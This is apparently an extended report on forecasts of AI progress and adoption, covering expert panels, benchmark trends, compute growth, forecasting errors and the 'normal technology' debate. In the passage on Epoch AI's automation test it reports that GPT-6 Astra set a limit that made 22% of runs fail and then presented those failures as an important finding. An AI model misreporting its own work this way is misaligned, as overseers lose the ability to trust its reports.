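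The median forecast among LEAP's experts was that white-collar employment would grow 2% from the start of 2025 to 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The experts were not asked how much of the difference AI would cause.

### Companionship

The 6% for daily companionship comes from an AP-NORC poll, in which 16% of adults said they had ever used AI this way. A quarter of the experts expected less than 16% of adults to use AI for companionship daily in 2040, while a tenth expected more than 60%. The public's median forecast was 20%. One expert with a high forecast compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Another, whose forecast was low, thought the market might be no larger than the quarter of adults who go to therapy.

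Later polls do not settle who is closer, because they measured different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026, and fewer for companionship. Those figures include people who did so less than daily. In May, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of adult internet users had social or emotional interactions with AI, including 8% who considered their chatbot a friend.

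Polls disagree even about how many people use AI every day for any purpose. Gottfried and colleagues put daily chatbot use at about a quarter of adults in February. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* that only 8% were using AI at least six days a week in March, and 19% by August. If the 8% is right, it is hard to believe that 6% of adults were already using AI daily for companionship the previous summer.

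LEAP's rules make poll wording a serious problem for the forecast. The most recent reliable poll will settle the question, and "companionship" may include emotional support and social interaction, whereas AP-NORC let respondents define the word themselves. A new poll with broader wording could raise the share from 6% to 15% even if people's behavior stays the same.

In the spring of 2026, 68% of experts and 67% of the public told the Forecasting Research Institute that they expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Among superforecasters, 51% expected this.

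### Research papers

LEAP's forecast for science relies on a 2024 study that searched abstracts for keywords linked to modern AI methods. The share of papers with such a keyword roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022 in all three fields. Two more triplings at that pace would take it from 3% in 2022 to 27% in 2030, so the experts' median forecasts mostly extend a trend that began before ChatGPT.

Some of the low forecasts came from experts who expect AI to be used throughout science. One wrote that every researcher would be using it by 2030 but that few would say so in an abstract, just as nobody mentions having used a computer. A tenth of the experts expected less than 10% of papers to qualify, and another tenth expected more than 70%. Much of that gap may come from different expectations about what researchers will mention in their abstracts. By the 2040s, the number of qualifying papers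 could be falling even as scientists rely on AI more than ever.

### Teaching, translation and entertainment

There are far fewer forecasts for these uses. LEAP asked what share of class time American schoolchildren would spend with AI teaching tools in 2027 and 2030, but it dropped the answers because of "substantial misinterpretation". It also had no official figures to start from. The education company Cengage reported that the share of schoolchildren worldwide who had ever used AI rose from 37% in 2023 to 75% in 2024. A poll for the Walton Family Foundation found that 49% of American pupils were using ChatGPT for schoolwork every week in May 2024.

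Neither figure measures teaching. American pupils have about 28 hours of lessons a week, so half an hour a day with an AI tutor would be about 9% of class time. AI will probably set and mark most routine exercises in rich countries by 2046. Young children will still need an adult in the room, which limits how far schools can cut staff, however good the AI tutor is.

The best available forecast for translation is from ESPAI, whose 2022 panel expected AI to match a fluent amateur by 2027. Language models very probably meet that standard already in widely spoken languages. Languages with little written text will take longer, and so will contracts and medicine labels, because somebody has to answer for mistakes in them. By the 2040s most professional translators will probably be checking AI's work rather than writing first drafts.

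The same ESPAI panel expected AI to imitate a chosen singer convincingly by 2027 and to produce a Top 40 song by 2029. The Top 40 date also depends on listeners, who may reject a song once they know AI made it. Film is harder to forecast because a story must stay consistent for about two hours. The closest comparison is an AI-written bestseller, which must also stay consistent at length and which researchers in 2019 forecast for 2034. AI-made films should be common well before 2046, but it is unclear how many people will want to watch them.

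### Software flaws and weapons

The most useful scored forecast about software flaws is for Cybench, the hacking benchmark on which AI beat the median forecast for 2025 by 20 points. LEAP's ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered financial losses from cybercrime instead. Losses are a poor measure of AI's skill at finding flaws, because that skill helps both attackers and defenders.

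By the early 2030s, software companies will probably use AI to search every major program for flaws before release. Repairs will lag behind discovery, especially in cars, medical equipment and factory controls that owners seldom update. Some machines sold today will still be running in 2046 with flaws that AI could have found in minutes.

Autonomous weapons already exist, if the term means weapons that pick a target and attack it without further approval. Israel's Harpy drone, which dives on enemy radar transmitters, dates from the 1990s. The open questions are how widely armed forces will use such weapons against people and vehicles, and how much human approval they will require. Armed forces keep much of this secret, so even a precise forecast would be hard to score. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, which gives every army a reason to let the drone finish an attack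 alone. Most large armed forces will therefore probably have such weapons by 2046 unless governments agree on an enforceable ban, though no panel median supports this estimate.

### How far to trust the numbers

LEAP measured how much of the spread in its forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. The usual way to split a total spread is

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

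Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, and each allows for a typical error of 10 points. The first term, uncertainty, is 10² = 100. The second, disagreement, is also 100, because each expert is 10 points from their average of 20%. Each term therefore contributes half of the total. Across all its questions, LEAP found nearly the same split, with 49% from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

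The range in the table for 2030 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the experts' central forecasts. For work hours, the middle half of those forecasts runs from 9% to 30%. Including each expert's own uncertainty widens the range to between 7% and 35%. In the public's forecasts, by contrast, only 37% of the variation came from individuals' own uncertainty, and the rest came from disagreement between people.

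The experts' professions explain little of their disagreement, so relying on only one profession would not improve the forecast much. LEAP made 408 pairwise comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and found significant differences in 32, compared with the roughly 20 expected by chance.

The panel's long-range views are fairly stable. In 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and farming is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These forecasts could still be wrong, and they can't be scored yet.

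### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's most disputed result came from a question that described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any software engineer. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, and the institute's launch summary presented these predicted shares as the probability of each scenario.

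Critics objected in 2025 that the scenario an expert chose as the best match might still not match the expert's views well. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person up to a day. An expert who thought AI would barely improve still had to choose it, and the label "slow" may have made faster progress seem normal.

Predicting a vote is also different from giving a probability. An expert might see a 51% chance of a breakthrough that everyone would call rapid and a 49% chance of stagnation. The most likely share of votes for "rapid" is then 100%, while the average share over both outcomes is 51%, so two experts with identical beliefs could give different answers.

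The institute defended the question but accepted that its summary had left out an important qualification. In the corrected wording of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts gave a 23% chance of the world "most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. The critics seem to have had a point, because the public gave that scenario a higher chance (26%) than the experts did, even though it expected less progress on most other questions.

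A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), made better use of similar scenarios by asking for economic forecasts under each one. It counted a capability only if AI could match people's cost and reliability. On average, economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. If progress was rapid, they expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55%. Disagreement about the long-run economy was mostly over the effects of highly capable AI rather than when it would arrive, so better forecasts of capability would leave much of it unresolved.

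### Specialised services or general models

All these forecasts leave open what kind of system will do the work. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected many specialised ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people build AI to deliver particular results within limits of time and cost. Developing AI also consists of specific tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece. The result would be a growing collection of services, some of which create new services. Together they could do whatever a single general system could, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own.

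Weather forecasting fits his account well. GraphCast is far smaller than a large language model, so using a general model for forecasts would add cost without any obvious benefit. AlphaFold, Waymo's cars and most radiology software are also specialised. They work from measurements rather than text, and regulators find it easier to approve a system with one stated purpose.

The opposing view is that general models will absorb most tasks, and since 2022 the evidence has mostly favoured it for work with words, symbols or code. General models overtook DeepMind's specialised systems at the Mathematical Olympiad, and ChatGPT alone met several ESPAI milestones. Many people who want company also seem to turn to the general assistant they already have. Character.ai, a service built for companionship, had about 20 million monthly users worldwide when LEAP wrote its question, but Gottfried and colleagues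 found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and about one in ten or fewer used Character.ai.

The two views are partly compatible, because a company can build a specialised product on a general model. One LEAP panellist expected most office workers to use AI inside their usual editors, email and calendars. To them it would look like dozens of narrow services, though a few general models would run them all. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents likewise had one narrow job but all ran on a general model.

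Robotics is the best field to watch for a shift from narrow to general models. If broadly trained models keep matching single-task ones, as they did in the Toyota Research Institute's trials, general models could take on physical work too. Weather models and safety-critical controls would probably stay separate from general models for longer, because speed and predictable behaviour matter more there than breadth.

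### When general AI might arrive

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did come by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

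The widely quoted date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that general AI does not arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance by 2050 to 40% and moves the date by which the chance reaches 50% to about 2057. Drawing a straight line between the published dates gives roughly a one-in-three chance by 2046. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate answers.

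The date seems more likely to be too late than too early. The 2023 ESPAI panel's date of 2047 was for a harder milestone that included physical tasks. In the same survey, LEAP's experts also gave a date of 2030 for eight-hour programming tasks, which already looks about four years too late.

Even an accurate date would not mark the end of narrow AI. The definition requires success in every non-physical occupation, so one that is hard to automate could delay the date for years after general models had taken over most office tasks. Hospitals that use AI to read scans will also still judge a system by how well it does that task.

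## Why forecasts miss, and in which direction

Forecasters have missed in both directions since the 1950s. In the table below, "too fast" means they expected more progress than occurred, and "too slow" means they expected less.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error | About |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion within ten years | It took forty | Too fast | Capability |
| Coulom, 2014: a program beats a top Go professional in about ten years | It took two | Too slow | Capability |
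| ESPAI panel, 2016: AI folds laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022 | Not by December 2026 | Too fast | Capability |
| Hypermind, 2021: best MATH score of 13% in June 2022 | 50% | Too slow | Capability |
| ESPAI panel, 2022: five tasks take AI four to ten years | ChatGPT did them within months | Too slow | Capability |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow | Capability |
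| AI Digest, late 2024: SWE-bench score of 88% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast | Capability |
| ESPAI panel, December 2024: AI solves a Millennium problem by about 2054 | 2026 | Too slow | Capability |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026: eight-hour programming tasks by 2030 | Reached or close by November 2026 | Too slow | Capability |
| Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists within five years, or ten at most | In 2026, clearance to read only the easiest mammograms alone | Too fast | Both |
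| Car and taxi executives, 2015–2019: large driverless fleets by about 2021 | A small service in Phoenix | Too fast | Deployment |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Far less across the industry | Too fast | Deployment |
| AI Digest, late 2024: three AI companies' revenue reaches $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow | Deployment |
| LEAP panel, 2025: AI assists 4% of work by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow | Deployment |

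In the table, six of the nine forecasts about capability alone were too slow, while the four about deployment alone were evenly split between too slow and too fast. The evidence is therefore stronger for the common claim that forecasters are too slow on capability than for the claim that they are too fast on deployment. The two deployment forecasts that were too fast came from executives describing their own products, while the other two came from panels with nothing to sell, so who makes a forecast may matter as much as what it is about.

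### Reading scores on the wrong scale

A benchmark score can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so it tends to climb slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Anyone who draws a straight line through the slow early stretch will guess too low. Converting the score to log-odds straightens the curve. For a score p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a score rises from 5% to 12% in a year. That is a gain of seven percentage points, or 0.95 in log-odds (from −2.94 to −1.99). Repeating the log-odds gain every year gives very different forecasts from repeating the percentage-point gain.

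| Year | Same gain in log-odds | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 48% | 26% |
| 4 | 70% | 33% |

There is a reason to expect steadier progress when scores are measured in log-odds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The log-odds of a correct answer are therefore a(θ − b), so if ability rises at a constant rate, they do too. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so the log-odds of its overall score follow this pattern only roughly.

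This mistake is consistent with the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, where scores on the hard problems had barely risen above zero, and Todd admits making it. But the log-odds of a score of zero are undefined, so the method could not be used until a model had solved a hard problem.

Using the wrong scale explains less of the forecasting miss on FrontierMath. The best score was 24% at the end of 2024 and 41% a year later. Extending that trend to the end of 2026 gives 57% on a linear scale and 60% in log-odds, because the two scales nearly agree in the middle of the range. The best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. Replacing the 24% with the 2% that models scored just before o3 gives 96% in log-odds, which is close, but few forecasters would have discarded the newer figure.

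That explanation does not fit the forecast for MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size", so there was hardly any trend to extend on any scale. Forecasters may instead have misjudged how hard the problems were. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90% on them, but they had only one hour for 20 problems and no calculator. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Ajeya Cotra's essay, looked through the problems and thought many needed only routine methods.

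Forecasters can also overestimate progress. Some who predicted too high a score on SWE-bench argued that scores approach the maximum quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. But Epoch AI found that the models it had run could solve only 87% of the problems between them. If that is the practical maximum, a score of 81% is 93% of the way there, and the steep part is over. Guessing also distorts the bottom of the scale. Random guessing yields about 25% on MMLU, so the 44% that models scored when the test came out was only a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

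### Growth in computing power and spending

AI companies improve their models partly by using more computing power to train them. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's data, training computation grew by a factor of 4.4 a year from 2010 to 2024, and has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020 for the most advanced models. The 4.4 rate amounts to about a billionfold increase over 14 years.

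The XPT's participants did not expect this growth to continue, and forecast that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost no more than $180 million. Lukas Finnveden recounts in a comment on Cotra's essay that those with low forecasts said training costs had stayed around $10 million for some years, the growth was unsustainable, large companies were cutting costs, and a shortage of data would keep models small.

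Spending that rises from $10 million in 2022 to $180 million in 2030 grows 44% a year. If computing power kept growing fivefold each year, its price would have to fall by a factor of about 3.5 annually to keep spending on that path. Doubling chip performance every two years, the industry's traditional pace, would lower the price by a factor of only 1.4 a year.

This error can explain why multi-year forecasts such as the XPT's missed, but it explains less well why Hypermind's MATH forecast was badly wrong within a year.

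The supply of AI hardware is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs. Some of those chips will run finished models, so training computation may not have grown as fast. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study for Google DeepMind that extended the trends in computing power, electricity and data to 2030 and found that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome.

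### Faster progress since 2024

Even a forecaster who had all these inputs right would have needed to foresee that progress would speed up. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best model's score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

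In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the speed-up more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, best described by one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

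The new pace seems to have held. The best model scored 154 on the index in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by October 2026, a rate of about 13 points a year.

Todd's habit of forecasting midway between the old trend and the new one was a sensible response to the uncertainty. Such a forecast will be wrong whichever trend holds, but by less than one based entirely on the wrong trend.

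AI may now be speeding up its own development, which would again make past trends a poor guide. In an 11-week study of Anthropic, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the company's current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-defined tasks and is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

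### One method, many tasks

Each ESPAI question covers a single task. In 2022, a researcher who was asked when AI would write a good school history essay might have looked for teams working on that task and found hardly any. But a company that trains a better general model can improve AI's essays, factual answers and code all at once, without planning for any of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's current model, also called GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks the model first in mathematics, with 170 points on a version of the index, but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. At 15 points a year, that gap is about ten weeks of progress.

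General models can't explain every advance that came sooner than forecast, because AlphaGo, AlphaFold and GraphCast were all specialised systems. All three learned from examples or practice, whereas earlier programs relied more on rules that people wrote. Forecasters who judged AI's prospects in Go, protein structure and weather by the record of those older programs therefore made a similar mistake.

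The explanation also has to account for slow progress on physical tasks such as laundry. Better language models have done little to improve how robots use their hands, because that skill depends on experience that nobody has written down. A general method helps only with tasks for which companies can get suitable data or practice.

### Habits from geopolitics

Most superforecasters proved themselves on questions about politics and economics with deadlines no more than a year or two away. Governments usually survive the year and most crises don't become wars, so someone who expects little change will score well. Expecting little change might work badly in a field where the best systems keep changing. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects, long-range questions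 or events unlike past ones.

The two XPT groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%, though there were only nine specialists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, suspected that the superforecasters were deferring to one another.

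The superforecasters' long-range answers also show signs of haste. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

Even so, a habit of expecting little change does not explain forecasting errors in general, as the XPT's climate questions showed. In 2022, AI researchers also underestimated how fast AI would progress, though they had no habits from forecasting geopolitics. The habit may help explain why superforecasters did worse than experts on AI, but not why both groups were wrong.

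### How many separate surprises

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the XPT superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and Olympiad results. These results were not independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. Multiplying the probabilities together, which gives about 3 in 100,000, makes the superforecasters look worse than they were.

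Suppose a superforecaster saw a 10% chance of rapid progress in language models, and gave the four results chances of 80%, 60%, 90% and 20% if it happened and much smaller chances if it didn't. This forecaster could have reported the same four probabilities, but would have put the chance of all four results happening together at about 0.9%, nearly 300 times the product of those probabilities. The single mistake of giving too little weight to rapid progress would then account for most of the apparent failure.

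| Group | Chance of all four if independent | Highest possible chance of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Experts | 0.2% | 8.6% |

The right-hand column shows each group's probability for the least likely of the four results, because all four together can't be more likely than that one. Correlation also narrows the gap between the groups. The results would favour the experts by about 65 to one if they were independent, but by less than four to one if they were perfectly correlated.

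The same problem affects the whole record since 2021. Language models largely explain the misses on MATH and the ChatGPT tasks, and reasoning models largely explain those on Olympiad gold, the Millennium problems and long programming tasks. If each group counts as one surprise, and Go, protein structures and weather prediction are added, AI has arrived earlier than forecast five times. It also arrived later than forecast five times, in chess, StarCraft, laundry, radiology and driving, so this count gives no evidence that forecasters are biased in either direction.

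That count is crude and could mislead someone planning for the future. General models now do a large share of what people use narrow AI for, so a wrong forecast about them affects translators, programmers and mathematicians at once, even though it counts as one error when judging forecasters.

### Which misses people remember

Even well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes miss badly. A writer who collected only those misses could tell many stories about experts caught unprepared, but the stories wouldn't be evidence of bias.

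Testimony has the same weakness, because reporters and senators had less reason to seek out researchers who had expected roughly what happened. Cotra quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had once thought that anything like a human mind was "hundreds of years" away, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who told a Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised.

Lists of questions fixed in advance are better evidence, because nobody can pick the misses afterwards. Forecasts on the 2016 ESPAI list showed no clear lean in either direction, and Metaculus's AI questions up to 2021 gave weak evidence that users had expected too much progress. Misses on the AI Digest's five benchmarks were almost balanced between overestimates and underestimates. Forecasts on the XPT's language questions and ESPAI's 2022 list clearly underestimated progress, as did the two clear misses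 among Todd's formal forecasts. Selecting misses afterwards therefore makes underestimation look like an older and broader pattern than it is, but doesn't explain the misses since 2021.

Forecasting platforms prefer milestones that anyone can judge, such as an exam score, to avoid arguments over the result. AI companies can also train models most easily on tasks whose results are easy to judge. Most scored forecasts are therefore about the work on which AI has improved fastest, and there is no comparable record of forecasts about managing a team or negotiating a contract.

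### Test scores and useful work

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested how much of its own work AI could do. It gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff then marked the results against the standard they apply to one another's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI.

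In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. The paper calls that a failed task, because every piece of work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better at well-defined jobs such as data analysis than at jobs that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

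In November Hong reported another round with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

These results make benchmark scores a weaker guide to how well AI can do jobs, but they don't justify confidence that AI will stay unhelpful. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month. Epoch AI had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and the staff had partly automated it. If an automation test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will look unready however much it improves.

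Getting from 82% to 100% may still take a long time. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. Even at 98% per requirement, nearly one piece in five would have a fault, and someone would have to check every piece to find the faulty ones.

### Reliability, regulation, hardware and demand

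The most general reason that AI spreads more slowly than test scores suggest is that a service must work reliably in conditions its developers never tried, while a demonstration only has to work once. The software company Epic sold American hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. The program had learned partly from whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection.

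Regulation and hardware delay AI in some fields but not others. Medicare's payment rules protect the radiologist's role in giving the final reading, and California can take Waymo off its freeways overnight. A laundry robot doesn't need a regulator's permission, but a manufacturer has to build each one. Software companies face neither constraint, which helps explain how AI companies' revenue almost quintupled in 2025 while driverless taxis remained below 1% of American ride-hailing.

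Demand is the hardest of the four to predict because it can make forecasts miss in either direction. Cheaper scans led doctors to order more of them, so radiologists kept their jobs. Programmers adopted AI so eagerly that many in METR's second trial withheld tasks rather than do them without it.

Brooks allows twenty years for software to spread. His example is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991. Every computer science graduate student knew of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. He also says that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid demonstrations, and that a technology reshapes an economy only after more than fifty years of wide use.

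### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, turned such observations into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of life but took decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In his example, early adopters use the editor to create simple apps, and larger changes in how people use software come later.

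Each of these stages has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not by itself speed up the others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends little on predicting capabilities correctly, and they say it would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast.

Electricity is a precedent for how slowly a new technology can bring gains. Factories gained little from it for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners replaced their steam engines but changed nothing else. The large gains came when they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, hired differently and gave workers more autonomy, changes that nobody could have worked out in a laboratory.

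AI systems improve more slowly when their mistakes can do harm. AlphaZero mastered chess after only a few hours of playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until they had shown that each version was safe. Much of the knowledge within a firm is also unwritten, so AI may have to go through this cycle separately in each industry, or even each company.

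Where mistakes can do serious harm, the delay in adoption can be very long. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as who might commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used the kind of neural network behind modern language models. High adoption figures can also overstate how much a technology is used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

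*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of this, including that benchmarks can mislead, that reliability lags behind capability, and that adoption is slow where safety matters. It objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, so "normal" understates the stakes. This objection is about how large the effects will be and doesn't challenge the argument about their speed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also insist that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

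AI companies' revenue is a stronger challenge, because it exceeded the forecasts of even the AI Digest's optimistic respondents. Businesses don't usually multiply their spending on something they haven't begun to use. Still, the share of working hours that AI assists has grown steadily, not explosively. Both can be true if a few heavy users, such as programmers, account for most of the revenue.

Weather forecasting is another exception, because public services adopted AI quickly even though lives depend on their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the services ran the new model beside the old one, which changed one step in an existing process and required no reorganisation.

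The deepest disagreement is over whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. An AI agent can rewrite a company's old software, learn its procedures from its files and help train its staff, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. If AI does this well, adoption could take years instead of decades. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But this is easiest at an AI company, and a hospital needs its regulator's consent as well as the software.

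Narayanan and Kapoor made at least one prediction that others can check. They expected that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. By mid-2026, the best systems had roughly matched superforecasters but not surpassed them, so the prediction still holds, though narrowly.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called AI a transformative general-purpose technology and announced a research organisation to study what holds it back. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. Evidence from medicine and driving supports them so far. Their timescale of decades looks too long for software and research, where one person can start using a new model the day it comes out.

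### What separates early fields from late ones

AI has tended to beat forecasts where developers could check its answers quickly, run trials cheaply, do without new physical equipment and use the result without a licence.

| Field | Quick checking | Cheap trials | No new equipment | No licence | AI against expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early |
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early |
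| Programming | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early |
| Protein structures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early |
| StarCraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late |
| Folding laundry | Yes | No | No | Yes | Late |
| Reading scans | No | No | Yes | No | Late |
| Driverless taxis | No | No | No | No | Late |

Quick checking and easy trials mostly affect capability, because they determine how much practice a system gets. Equipment and licences mostly affect deployment. Software matched radiologists on some narrow tests within a year of Hinton's speech, using images from existing scanners, but it wasn't allowed to read scans alone until most of a decade later. With laundry, the obstacle came earlier, in developing the capability. Anyone can judge a folded shirt and nobody needs a licence to fold one, but each practice attempt takes time on a physical robot.

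StarCraft has all four features, but the 2016 panel still overestimated progress on it. The most likely reason is that companies lost interest, because a program that beats the best players earns little money and by the 2020s language models offered far more. The same may be true of Angry Birds. The four features make fast progress possible, but someone also has to fund the work.

Nine fields is a small sample, and it is easy to find features that fit them once the results are known. Epoch AI's analysis gives some independent support, because the measures that sped up after 2024 were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. A proper test would sort other fields by the same four features now, record forecasters' expectations for each, and see by 2030 which ones AI reached earlier than forecast.
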